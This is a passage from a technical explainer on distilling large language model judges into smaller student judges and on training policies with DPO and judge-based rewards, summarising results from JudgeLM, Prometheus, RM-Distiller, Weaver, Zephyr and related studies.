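Ties also cause many apparent contradictions. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustJudge* that Llama-3.1-70B's scores conflicted with its direct comparisons on 23.3% of pairs. Its comparisons also contradicted one another in 15.2% of small groups of answers. In some groups A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, but more often A tied with B and B with C, while A and C did not tie. Using expected scores on a finer scale reduced conflicts between scores and comparisons to 14.9%, and breaking ties with the judge's probabilities reduced contradictions among comparisons to 4.4%. The pattern with ties isn't always a mistake, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable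 one. A tied pair isn't useful for DPO, but a student judge that learns score gaps can use it as an example of a gap near zero.

Repeated sampling helps to find uncertain labels. If five identical requests produce three votes for A and two for B, the builder can drop the pair, give it less weight or record a 60% preference for A. Repeating a request mostly reproduces the teacher's consistent errors, so it makes sense to do this only for close pairs. Removing every pair with conflicting judgements leaves cleaner labels, but the student then sees fewer of the close cases that it will later have to judge.

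### The cost of more candidates

Scoring takes one request per answer. Comparing every pair of *n* answers takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 requests, or twice as many if the teacher sees each pair in both orders.

| Candidate answers | Requests to score each | Requests to compare all pairs in both orders | Requests for a knockout in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 56 | 14 |
| 16 | 16 | 240 | 30 |

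Comparing every pair of eight candidates in both orders requires the teacher to read 14 times as much answer text as scoring them would. A knockout, in which the winner of each comparison goes on to the next, requires much less reading but only finds the best answer. That may be enough for DPO, because the choice of rejected answer mattered little in the experiments by Pan and colleagues.

Comparing answers helps more when the teacher is a strong model. GPT-4o reached 90.5% on RewardBench when it compared answers and 88.0% when it scored them, while Llama-3.1-8B did better with scores. GPT-4o could also rank a whole list in one request. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preferences, its ranking of six answers put 86.8% of pairs in the right order, compared with 83.2% for expected scores. But ranking a list was the method most sensitive to the order in which the answers were presented,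 so a builder should shuffle the list and ask again.

### RM-Distiller: using more of the teacher

Many student judges learn only from the teacher's choices. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*, also used the teacher's ability to edit, score and write answers. The student was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters, and the teacher was either GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B. The main experiment used 10,000 instructions and worked as follows:

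1. Four small models answered each instruction. The teacher compared two of the answers, chosen at random.
2. The teacher wrote its own answer, explained why the rejected answer was worse, and edited the rejected answer as little as possible to bring it up to the same standard. In one example, the rejected answer used `L[0]` to get the last item of a Python list, and the edit changed only this to `L[-1]`.
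3. The teacher scored the edited answer out of 10, with the rejected answer's score and its own explanation in view.
4. The student learned to match the gap between the two scores. If the rejected answer had a 3 and the edited one an 8, the student's rewards for them should differ by 5.
5. The student also practised writing the teacher's answers, to stop it losing its general command of language while it learned to score.

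The researchers added these parts to ordinary training one at a time. RM-Bench, the second test in the table, measures whether a judge can detect small differences in content without being swayed by style.

| Training | GPT-4o as teacher: RewardBench / RM-Bench | Qwen3-14B as teacher: RewardBench / RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 70.3% / 55.9% | 71.8% / 56.7% |
| Adding score gaps | 72.7% / 57.3% | 75.7% / 59.5% |
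| Adding edited answers | 76.8% / 58.8% | 78.7% / 61.5% |
| Adding practice on the teacher's answers | 79.5% / 61.1% | 80.2% / 62.7% |
| The teacher itself | 82.4% / 67.6% | 83.9% / 69.8% |

Training on the edited answers seems to have made the GPT-4o student rely less on style, as the researchers intended. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more impressive style, its accuracy rose from 19.0% to 34.6%, which is still worse than guessing. On the easy pairs, where style points to the right answer, its accuracy fell from 90.9% to 79.8%, which is also what one would expect if it relied less on style. The researchers added the edited pairs to the original ones, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

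Showing the teacher the earlier score and explanation, rather than having it score the pair afresh, raised the Qwen3 student's RewardBench accuracy from 75.8% to 78.7%. Without that context, the teacher often gave the two similar answers nearly equal scores. The teacher may also score its own edits too generously, which this test did not measure. Keeping only edits that improved the score by more than three points worked best, at 80.2%. The reported average with no minimum is 79.2%, but the four category results beside it average 76.9%, so filtering may have helped by more than the reported one percentage point.

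Qwen3's open weights let the student match the teacher's full token probabilities as well as its text, which raised accuracy from 78.9% to 80.2% on RewardBench and from 60.4% to 62.7% on RM-Bench. The researchers compared these settings on the same benchmarks they used for the main results, so the final figures may be slightly too high.

The method also needed far fewer instructions. With 1,000 instructions, the GPT-4o student scored 76.1% on RewardBench, compared with 70.3% when it was trained on choices alone with 10,000. Each instruction takes about four requests to the teacher instead of one, so the total is still lower, at about 4,000 requests instead of 10,000, though several of the replies are much longer.

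Zhou and colleagues also tested two ways of using critiques. SynRM, which gives the student a critique from the teacher with each answer, scored 75.4% on RewardBench with GPT-4o as teacher. But the teacher must keep writing critiques when the student is in use, which removes much of the benefit of having a student. CLoud, which trains the student to write its own critique before scoring an answer, reached only 64.2%. This was lower than training on choices alone, possibly because a model this small can't write critiques good enough to help it.

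Llama-3-8B trained with GRPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 20.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0 when RM-Distiller's judge supplied the reward, and 17.9% when the choice-only judge did. GPT-4o was both the teacher and the grader, so the policy may partly have learned GPT-4o's preferences. In a separate customer-service test, five people rated answers from policies based on Qwen3-8B on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 3.1 before this training, 3.4 after training with the choice-only judge and 3.5 after training with RM-Distiller's. The 0.1-point difference between the two judges, which the paper calls a large margin, is a third of the 0.3-point improvement from the choice-only judge.

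## Training a small judge on the teacher's judgements

Once the labels are clean, the builder has to choose whether the student should learn to produce a single number for each answer, the teacher's score in words, or the teacher's reasoning followed by its verdict.

### Learning from pairs

Reward models such as UltraRM learn from preference pairs. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. The student gives each answer a score *r*, and the model turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

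P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected))

The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. It is small when the student scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one, and large when the student does the reverse.

| Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability that the chosen answer wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
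| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |

Only the difference between two answers' scores matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. A builder therefore can't use a score of 7.3 to decide whether an answer is good, only to compare it with another answer to the same prompt.

Training on plain choice labels also keeps widening the gap between the student's scores for the two answers, even when the teacher found them close. If the builder has the teacher's probabilities, the loss can use them instead. For example, if the teacher gave answer A a 65% chance of being better, this loss is lowest when the student scores A 0.62 higher than the other answer, which means the student also gives A a 65% chance.

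The student gives each answer a single score, so it cannot reproduce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Training on such a cycle pulls the three scores together. This helps if the cycle came from the teacher's mistakes, but it loses information if each choice had a different good reason.

### Learning scores and reasoning

A student that writes text can learn the teacher's scores by supervised fine-tuning. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, score answers from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these judgements. Some students learned to write the score immediately. Others learned to reason first, in two stages:

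1. Supervised fine-tuning taught the student to reproduce the teacher's full reasoning and then its score.
2. In GRPO, the student judged each answer eight times. Each attempt earned 1 − (difference from the teacher's score)²/81. If the teacher gave a 7, a student that wrote 7 earned 1, one that wrote 5 earned 0.95, and one that wrote 0 earned 0.40. An unusable output earned −1.

The second stage mainly reduced the share of malformed outputs from the students, from 5–10% to under 1%. These outputs were often malformed because the student repeated itself or never stopped. The second stage also took more compute, at 640 GPU-hours for every 100 training steps, compared with about 80 for one pass through the data in the first stage. A builder who can rerun a failed judgement may not need the second stage.

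The first stage is harder to skip. An 8-billion-parameter student trained by reinforcement learning alone agreed less closely with the teacher (0.86 instead of 0.89 on the alpha scale explained below). *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* points to a likely reason. A reward for the right verdict gives equal credit to every token before it, including those where the judge chose its criteria, so a student that prefers the correct answer because it is longer gets the same reward as one that checked the facts.

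### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement, the share of verdicts that match, is easy to understand but misleading when most verdicts are alike. If the teacher passes 90 answers out of 100, a student that passes everything agrees with the teacher 90% of the time without having learned which answers the teacher would fail.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between the two judges on the same answer, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between two verdicts drawn at random from all the verdicts both judges gave. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives about 0. In every case in the table, the student agrees with the teacher on 90 of 100 answers.

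| Teacher's verdicts | Student's verdicts | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 pass, 10 fail | 100 pass | 90% | −0.05 |
| 90 pass, 10 fail | 90 pass, 10 fail, with 5 failures in common | 90% | 0.45 |
| 50 pass, 50 fail | 50 pass, 50 fail, with 45 failures in common | 90% | 0.80 |

For numerical scores, alpha usually squares the difference, so one disagreement of five points counts as much as 25 disagreements of one point. Many papers instead report Pearson correlation, which measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. A student that marks every answer two points below the teacher still has a perfect correlation of 1. The two-point gap is harmless if the builder only ranks answers, but if there is a pass mark, the student can fail answers that the teacher would pass.

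Another common measure is F1, which falls when a judge misses a rare verdict or gives it wrongly. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested judges on ToxicChat, a set of user messages, few of which are toxic. Auto-J, a fine-tuned judge with 13 billion parameters, was about 7 points behind GPT-4 on accuracy (87.4% against 94.5%) but about 31 points behind on F1 (52.2% against 82.8%).

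### From agreement with the teacher to agreement with people

Suppose the teacher makes the same choice as people on 80 pairs out of 100, and the student makes the same choice as the teacher on 90. Since there are only two options, each of the student's ten departures turns a right choice into a wrong one or a wrong choice into a right one. How often the student matches people depends on where those ten fall:

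- If all ten fall on pairs the teacher got right, the student matches people on 80 − 10 = 70.
- If all ten fall on the teacher's errors, it matches people on 80 + 10 = 90.
- If they are independent of the teacher's errors, eight fall on right choices and two on wrong ones, which gives 80 − 8 + 2 = 74.

To do as well as the teacher, the student must disagree with it on five wrong choices and five right ones. That is a quarter of the teacher's 20 wrong choices and a sixteenth of its 80 right ones, so the student must be four times as likely to disagree when the teacher is wrong as when it is right.

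Real students probably do somewhat better than 74, because both models have trouble with hard pairs. Suppose 30 of the pairs are hard, the teacher gets 12 of those wrong, and eight of the student's departures from the teacher fall at random among the 30. The student then agrees with people on about 77 pairs. Random departures can't make the student more accurate than the teacher unless the teacher gets some group of pairs wrong more often than right.

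So "90% agreement with GPT-4" leaves a 20-point range for the figure most builders care about. Testing the student on the human-labelled pairs used to check the teacher can narrow that range, if the builder kept those pairs out of training. If the judges can also declare a tie, the student's prospects are slightly worse, because it may disagree with a wrong verdict from the teacher and still be wrong.

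### The first student judges

In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) spent about $4,000 on GPT-4's scores and explanations for 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained students with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, and found that model size mattered more than the amount of training data. The largest student agreed with GPT-4 on 85.4% of test pairs after training on only 3,500 examples, and on 90.1% after training on all 100,000. The smallest reached 83.7% with all 100,000.

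On PandaLM's separate human-labelled test, the 33-billion-parameter student agreed with the human labels on 75.2% of pairs, while its teacher, GPT-4, agreed on 66.5%. But when Huang and colleagues ran the same test with GPT-4's November 2023 version, it scored 75.8%. Much of the student's apparent lead may therefore have come from the GPT-4 version or prompt used in the first comparison.

The students' agreement with GPT-4 also depended on the format of their training examples. A 7-billion-parameter student trained without reference answers agreed with GPT-4 on 75.9% of pairs. When the researchers gave it a reference answer for each question, which ought to help, its agreement fell to 73.1%. A student trained with references reached 80.2%. Training on a mix of both kinds of example solved the problem, and agreement was 76.9% without references and 80.4% with them.

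In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter student to apply any criterion a user wrote. GPT-4 expanded 50 handwritten rubrics into 1,000 and then wrote 20,000 instructions for them. For each instruction, it wrote five answers, one meant to earn each score from 1 to 5, with matching feedback. The student was given the answer to be graded, the rubric and a reference answer, and it wrote feedback before giving a score.

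| Test | Prometheus's correlation with GPT-4 | GPT-4's correlation with itself on a second run |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions, rubrics from training | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| New instructions, new rubrics | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Vicuna Bench | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| MT-Bench | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| FLASK | 0.47 | 0.84 |

The student handled new rubrics well when the data came from the same process as its training data. On three outside benchmarks, the correlation between its scores and GPT-4's fell by almost half. Kim and colleagues suggest that this happened because their prompts were long and detailed, while the benchmarks' prompts were short.

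The labels in the first two rows were the scores GPT-4 was aiming for when it wrote the answers, not scores it gave after reading them. When GPT-4 later graded those answers, its scores correlated with the labels at only 0.74. The student probably did better because it had learned what GPT-4's imitation of a three-point answer looks like, which is little use for grading anyone else's work.

The variety of rubrics did matter. A student trained on just 12 broad rubrics scored 0.45 on the new ones, no better than the same model before training.

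### What the early students lost

Huang and colleagues ran four fine-tuned judges, including JudgeLM and Prometheus, on one another's tests and on several new ones. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter version of JudgeLM with GPT-4.

| Test | JudgeLM-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM's own test | 82.4% | 84.2% |
| PandaLM's test, with human labels | 68.2% | 75.8% |
| Safety of answers | 82.5% | 98.8% |
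| Conversations with several turns | 48.7% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary pairs from LLMBar | 62.0% | 93.5% |
| LLMBar pairs where the wrong answer looks better | 23.1–46.8% | 64.2–76.6% |
| Scoring single answers (correlation with Prometheus's labels) | 0.40 | 0.74 |

On its own test, the student was within two points of GPT-4. The gap was wider on unfamiliar data, and on pairs designed to mislead, the student did worse than chance. It had evidently learned to reward fluent, detailed writing, which in ordinary data is usually also good writing.

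The student judges also adapted poorly to new criteria. When the researchers rewrote Auto-J's prompt to ask specifically about factual accuracy, it judged 58.3% of question-answering items correctly, compared with 59.6% under its original, general prompt. A specific prompt made similarly little difference to Prometheus, even though it was trained on a thousand rubrics. Adding worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%, but this is weaker evidence of a fault specific to student models, because the examples also cut GPT-4's accuracy from 75.8% to 64.9%.

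Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning turns a language model into a classifier for one task. To test this, they trained a far smaller model, DeBERTa, on JudgeLM's data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, compared with 82.4% for a 7-billion-parameter language model. The students they trained also agreed with one another much more than with GPT-4. Averaging several students of one teacher will therefore probably do little to cancel out their errors, because the students share so many of them.

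### Student judges in 2025 and 2026

Recent specialised judges are stronger, but their skill is still uneven. *JudgePanel (2026)* compared them with general models on four benchmarks and found no consistent advantage, even at 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored 79.2% on RewardBench but 56.5% on JudgeBench, which consists of difficult pairs where one answer is objectively correct. Not all of these judges learned from a larger model, so the result concerns specialisation more than distillation. The RM-Distiller students did learn from a larger model, and they were also closer to their teachers on RewardBench than on the subtler pairs of RM-Bench.

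Meanwhile, small general models have become much better judges without special training. In *SLMJury (2026)*, Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, agreed with the reference verdicts on 89.6% of items across eight benchmarks, and Qwen3-4B agreed on 87.8%. Some of those benchmarks are mathematics tests, where judging can be as simple as matching a final number. On those tests, eight of 13 judges did better with a quick verdict than with long reasoning. Model size still makes a difference on harder comparisons. On the Chat Hard pairs used by Jayarao and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B scored only 60.1% even with reasoning, almost 19 points below Qwen3-4B.

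A builder should test the untrained base model first, with reasoning switched on, because a student that scores 85% after training on 100,000 labels has gained only two percentage points if it started at 83%.

Distillation is still worthwhile when the task is narrow and there are many judgements to make. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning (2026)* used GPT-4o's verdicts on single rubric items to train a probe on Qwen3-1.7B. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations instead of its text. When used as the reward for training a policy, the probe gave better results than an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts, and took far less time. A probe trained on science questions also maintained its agreement with GPT-4o on medical ones. The probe's task was easier than JudgeLM's, because the rubric specified what to check,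 and checking each item separately leaves less room for general impressions. The study did not measure agreement with people.

### Confidence and reasons

A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that verdicts given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

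A student judge's calibration depends on whether "right" means agreeing with the teacher or agreeing with people. The student in the earlier example matches the teacher on 90% of pairs and people on 74%. If its average confidence is 90%, it looks calibrated on the teacher's labels but is overconfident by 16 points about what people prefer.

The teacher may already be overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge (2025)* tested 14 general models on JudgeBench and found that this was common. Some training methods may make it worse. *The Illusion of Certainty (2026)* reports that many models were 99–100% confident on average while answering only 56–72% of questions correctly, and attributes this to on-policy distillation and RLHF. However, it tested models on answering questions, and the developers of several of those models have not published how they trained them, so the explanation is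 uncertain for judges.

Training the small judge on the teacher's confidence as well as its labels can help. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement (2026)* asked GPT-5-nano to label sentences and state its confidence, then trained BERT, a much smaller model, on the resulting probabilities. If GPT-5-nano chose one of five labels with 80% confidence, that label got a probability of 80% and the other four got 5% each. BERT's calibration error was lower than GPT-5-nano's, probably because training averaged out GPT-5-nano's erratic confidence on individual sentences. The task was text classification, but the same method would work for scores from 1 to 5.

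A probe can also estimate the student's confidence from its activations. *Calibrating LLM Judges (2025)* found that, for both prompted and fine-tuned judges, a probe gave better-calibrated estimates than asking the judge how sure it was or sampling it repeatedly, and needed about a tenth of the computation.

Even an imperfect confidence score is useful for deciding which cases to send back to the teacher. Huang and colleagues measured how spread out the student's token probabilities were, subtracted the same figure for the model before fine-tuning, and sent the less certain half of the cases to GPT-4. This raised JudgeLM's score on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 75.1%, almost level with GPT-4's 75.8%, at half the API cost of using GPT-4 for every case. On the safety test, its score rose from about 82% to 96.4%. This method can't be used when only the teacher's archived labels are available.

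The evidence on written reasons is mixed. People preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's in 58.6% of comparisons, mostly faulting GPT-4's for being vague and Prometheus's for being too harsh. But the comparisons covered only 45 items, none on coding or mathematics, and a reader can like an explanation that has little to do with the score. Writing feedback did help the student during training, since without it the 7-billion-parameter version's correlation with GPT-4's labels fell from 0.86 to 0.67 on familiar rubrics.

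JudgeLM gives its scores before its explanations, so it can skip the explanations when nobody needs them. Skipping them let the 7-billion-parameter student judge 5,000 pairs in three minutes instead of 50. Putting the explanation first made almost no difference to agreement with GPT-4 (75.5%, against 75.9% with the score first). A builder who wants reasons for auditing should still have the student write them before the score, and check a sample by hand.

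### Weaver: many judges in one small model

The teacher can also be a group of models. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Weaver, which combines 33 open judges and reward models with up to 72 billion parameters. It is meant to pick a correct answer from 100 attempts at the same question by Llama 3.3 70B.

Weaver gives more weight to the more accurate judges, and estimates their accuracy mostly from how often they agree. Suppose three judges say whether answers are correct, and each is equally reliable on right and wrong answers. Judges 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66%, and 2 and 3 agree 62%. If their errors are independent and each judge does better than chance, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%. Weaver uses a fuller version of this calculation, which estimates each judge's reliability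 on right and wrong answers separately and needs labels for about 1% of the data. If judges share the same mistakes, their errors aren't independent, and the method overestimates their accuracy.

Running 33 judges on 100 answers takes a lot of compute, so the researchers distilled Weaver into a student model, ModernBERT-Large, which has 396 million parameters. The student reads a question and one answer, then predicts how likely Weaver would rate the answer to be correct. The table shows how often the selected answer was correct when the student trained on different shares of each benchmark.

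| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, no judge | 78.0% | 42.9% | 69.9% |
| Most common answer of 100 | 83.0% | 47.4% | 74.4% |
| Student trained on 5% | 78.4% | 42.6% | 69.2% |
| Student trained on 20% | 83.9% | 52.7% | 76.8% |
| Student trained on 50% | 88.2% | 63.1% | 83.7% |
| Student trained on 80% | 91.4% | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| Full Weaver | 93.4% | 73.2% | 90.2% |

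With 80% of the data, the student kept 98% of Weaver's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and about 95% of its gain over taking the first answer. Total computing per question, including writing the 100 answers, fell by 97%. The paper's headline reduction of 99.97% apparently covers only the judging.

With 5% of the training data, the student did no better than using no judge, so whatever it learned came from extensive practice on that benchmark. A model this small can hardly solve graduate-level physics problems, so it presumably recognises signs of a correct answer that recur within the set. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions. If the researchers divided it by question, the final test covered about 40 of them, and each was worth 2.5 percentage points. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe the small models as generalizable, but they did not report testing one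 on a benchmark it had not trained on.

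## Training a model's answers on the teacher's judgements

A builder who wants a model that writes better answers can train it directly on the teacher's judgements, without building a student judge first. If the judgements have already been collected, the usual method is DPO. If the teacher is still available, it can also score the student's new answers during training.

### How DPO learns from a pair

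DPO starts with two copies of the student policy. One copy, the reference model, stays fixed, and training changes the other. For each answer, DPO measures how much more or less likely the student has become to write it:

log-ratio = log(student's probability of the answer) − log(reference model's probability of the answer)

The loss for a preference pair is

loss = −log σ(β × (log-ratio of the chosen answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer))

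where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), and β is a constant that the builder sets, often to 0.1.

Suppose the log-ratio partway through training is +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one. The student is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen answer, and about 0.37 times as likely to write the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.574, the loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.55.

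| Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin (β = 0.1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| −1 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| +20 | −20 | 4 | 0.02 |

This is the Bradley–Terry loss used for student judges, with β times the log-ratio in place of the judge's score, so the policy serves as its own reward model.

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so a student can reduce it while becoming less likely to write either answer, as happens when the log-ratios are −1 and −4. A larger β keeps the student closer to the reference model. With β at 0.5, the pair in the worked example would already have a loss of 0.20, leaving much less for further changes to reduce.

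*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a version of the loss that omits the reference model and compares the student's raw probabilities. Long answers nearly always have lower raw probabilities than short ones, because each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below one. When the chosen answer is short and the rejected one is long, this version can give a loss close to zero before the student has learned anything. Including the reference model cancels out most of this effect.

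### Zephyr

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, gave developers of open models a simple recipe for this kind of training. They started from Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned the model on conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. After training on all 1.47 million of them, it made mistakes with capital letters and opened answers with remarks such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The researchers corrected and filtered the data, which left about 200,000 conversations.
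2. They made preference pairs from UltraFeedback. The answer with GPT-4's highest average rating was the chosen one, and one of the other three, picked at random, was the rejected one.
3. They trained the fine-tuned model on these pairs with DPO, using a β of 0.1.

The student wrote no new answers during training. A typical run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marked answers out of 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained on human feedback, scored 6.86, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 7.94. On AlpacaEval, Zephyr beat an older OpenAI model in 90.6% of comparisons, and Llama 2 Chat did so in 92.7%. Zephyr was much weaker than the commercial models in mathematics and coding.

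The researchers also tested the steps separately, with one pass through the data for each:

| Training given to Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on UltraFeedback's top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Training the model to copy the answers that GPT-4 rated highest made it worse, but training it with DPO to prefer them to other answers made it better, at least on MT-Bench. The rejected answers evidently carried useful information. On AlpacaEval, DPO's gain was only 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.2 points on each score, though the paper describes the gains on both tests as large. The final model did better after three passes of DPO, even though one pass was enough for it to rank every training pair correctly.

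The model trained with DPO alone scored low partly because of a formatting problem: it had apparently never learned when to stop. In one example, it gave the same correct answer to a riddle as the fully trained version, then kept writing the markers that separate turns in a chat.

GPT-4 supplied the training verdicts and also graded both tests. Tunstall and colleagues call this their main limitation, since GPT-4 tends to favour models distilled from it. They also did not train Zephyr for safety, which UltraFeedback's criteria leave out. When asked for a scam text message, Zephyr wrote one and added a disclaimer.

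### Judgements or the teacher's own answers?

GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the example conversations used to train Zephyr, and GPT-4, a stronger model, judged the preference pairs. The gain from DPO could therefore have come from the stronger teacher, in which case training Zephyr to copy GPT-4's answers might have worked just as well.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested this on models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families. Using about 46,000 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, they varied which model wrote the example answers (the paper's "teacher") and which judged (its "critic"). When training on judgements, they used 10% of the prompts for SFT and the rest for DPO, because SFT on more prompts had added little.

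| Example answers | Verdicts | Result on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all prompts | None | The baseline |
| GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, 90% of prompts | Better than the baseline, by more than 10 points for some models |
| GPT-4, all prompts | None | As good as GPT-3.5's answers with GPT-4's verdicts, or better |
| GPT-4, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, 90% of prompts | Little or no better than GPT-4's answers alone |

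The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues concluded that training on the verdicts had mostly compensated for weak example answers.

The result is surprising because GPT-4 both judged the training pairs and graded the test, using the same instructions, which should have favoured the students trained on its verdicts. GPT-4 may also have favoured the students that copied its answers, if it prefers writing that resembles its own. The test therefore doesn't show how human judges would rate the two kinds of student.

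Sharma and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a simulation in which a student and a teacher each choose among 100 possible answers. The student's choices centre on the 40th percentile for quality and the teacher's on the 80th. A student that imitates the teacher ends up near the 80th percentile. A student that learns from verdicts on its own answers improves but remains well below that, because it rarely writes a good answer for the judge to pick. The simulation also suggests that learning from verdicts could work better than imitation if the student sometimes writes answers better than the teacher's typical one. A judge can then pick out those answers and training can make them more common, whereas imitation also copies the teacher's ordinary answers.

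In the real experiments, GPT-4 chose between an answer from the student and one from the model that had written the examples. When that model was GPT-3.5, GPT-4 seldom had an option much better than a GPT-3.5 answer. Using GPT-4's own answers instead removed this limit.

The base model also limited how well the student performed. After training on GPT-4's verdicts, Mistral 7B had a win rate of 71.1% and Llama 7B 45.0%. When each was trained on the other's preference pairs, Mistral scored 68.5% and Llama 47.6%, so better pairs helped the weaker model only a little. Half the answers in each set came from GPT-3.5, so the exchange changed the data less than it might appear. This weakens the apparent conflict with the evidence from *CroCo* that students learn best from their own answers.

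Writing an answer may even take less computing than comparing two, since the judge has to read both first. People, however, usually find it much easier to compare two essays than to write one, and Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their result to human feedback. A one-word verdict can also still cost less than a full answer through an API, because providers usually charge several times more for each token a model writes than for each one it reads.

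Later experiments support parts of this account. Pan and colleagues found that DPO depends mainly on the quality of the chosen answer, which fits the idea that the students had lacked good examples. Judgements can still help a model that has already been trained extensively. Sun and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one such model, gained most from judgements of its own answers. Sharma and colleagues tested only one round of DPO on base models, and judgements of a student's own answers should help more in other settings. The chosen answers don't always have to be excellent, since delta learning improves models using pairs in which both answers are weak.

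If a builder has a strong teacher and permission to copy it, it makes sense to train the student first on the teacher's answers, then on the teacher's judgements of the student's answers. If only archived judgements remain, a current open-weight model can write the example answers, which will often be better than any in a 2023 archive.

### Rewarding a student with one token

When the teacher is available during training, it can judge each new answer as the student writes it. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, reduced this to a single token per answer. Their students solved school mathematics problems by writing short Python programs:

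1. The student writes a program for a problem.
2. The judge, Qwen3-8B, reads the problem and the program. The prompt asks whether the program is correct and allows only "Yes" or "No".
3. The researchers read the probabilities the judge gives to those two words. The reward is p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)), or zero if that comes to less than 0.35.
4. Reinforcement learning makes programs with high rewards more likely.

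If the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.3, the reward is 0.67. If it gives them 0.2 and 0.6, the result is 0.25, which is below the threshold, so the reward is zero. This doesn't require running the program or knowing the correct answer.

The method is fast. Scoring a sample of answers to 200 problems took Qwen3-8B 49 seconds with this method, 152 seconds with a rubric, and 360 seconds when it rated them on a scale. The method was also fairly accurate. Given a correct and an incorrect program for the same problem, the judge scored the correct one higher 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

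The main student was Galactica-125M, a very small model from 2022 with 125 million parameters. The researchers briefly trained it with SFT, then compared rewards on GSM8K, a standard test of school mathematics. They had 7,356 problems with known answers and 385,461 more that they treated as unlabelled.

| Training | Correct on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Short SFT only | 21.8% |
| Full SFT | 25.3% |
| Rewards for correct answers, labelled problems | 30.5% |
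| Judge's rewards, same problems | 29.2% |
| Judge's rewards, unlabelled problems | 33.1% |
| Rewards for correct answers on labelled problems, judge's rewards on unlabelled ones | 35.1% |
| Rewards for matching Qwen3-8B's quick answers to the unlabelled problems | 28.9% |
| Rewards for matching GPT-4's answers to the unlabelled problems | 36.0% |

On the same problems, the judge's rewards were slightly less useful than correct answers. They were more useful only when the student could practise on over 50 times as many problems. This is still an advantage where problems are plentiful and solutions are hard to get.

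The last two rows help compare training on judgements with training on answers. Qwen3-8B was more useful as a judge than as a source of answers, but the researchers made it answer without showing any reasoning, and it matched the dataset's GPT-4 answers only 49% of the time. It would have solved far more of the problems if allowed to reason, but would have used much more compute per problem. GPT-4's answers were more useful than Qwen3-8B's judgements. Shen and colleagues did not report results for fine-tuning the student on the judge's own worked solutions, a comparison needed in light of Sharma and colleagues' work.

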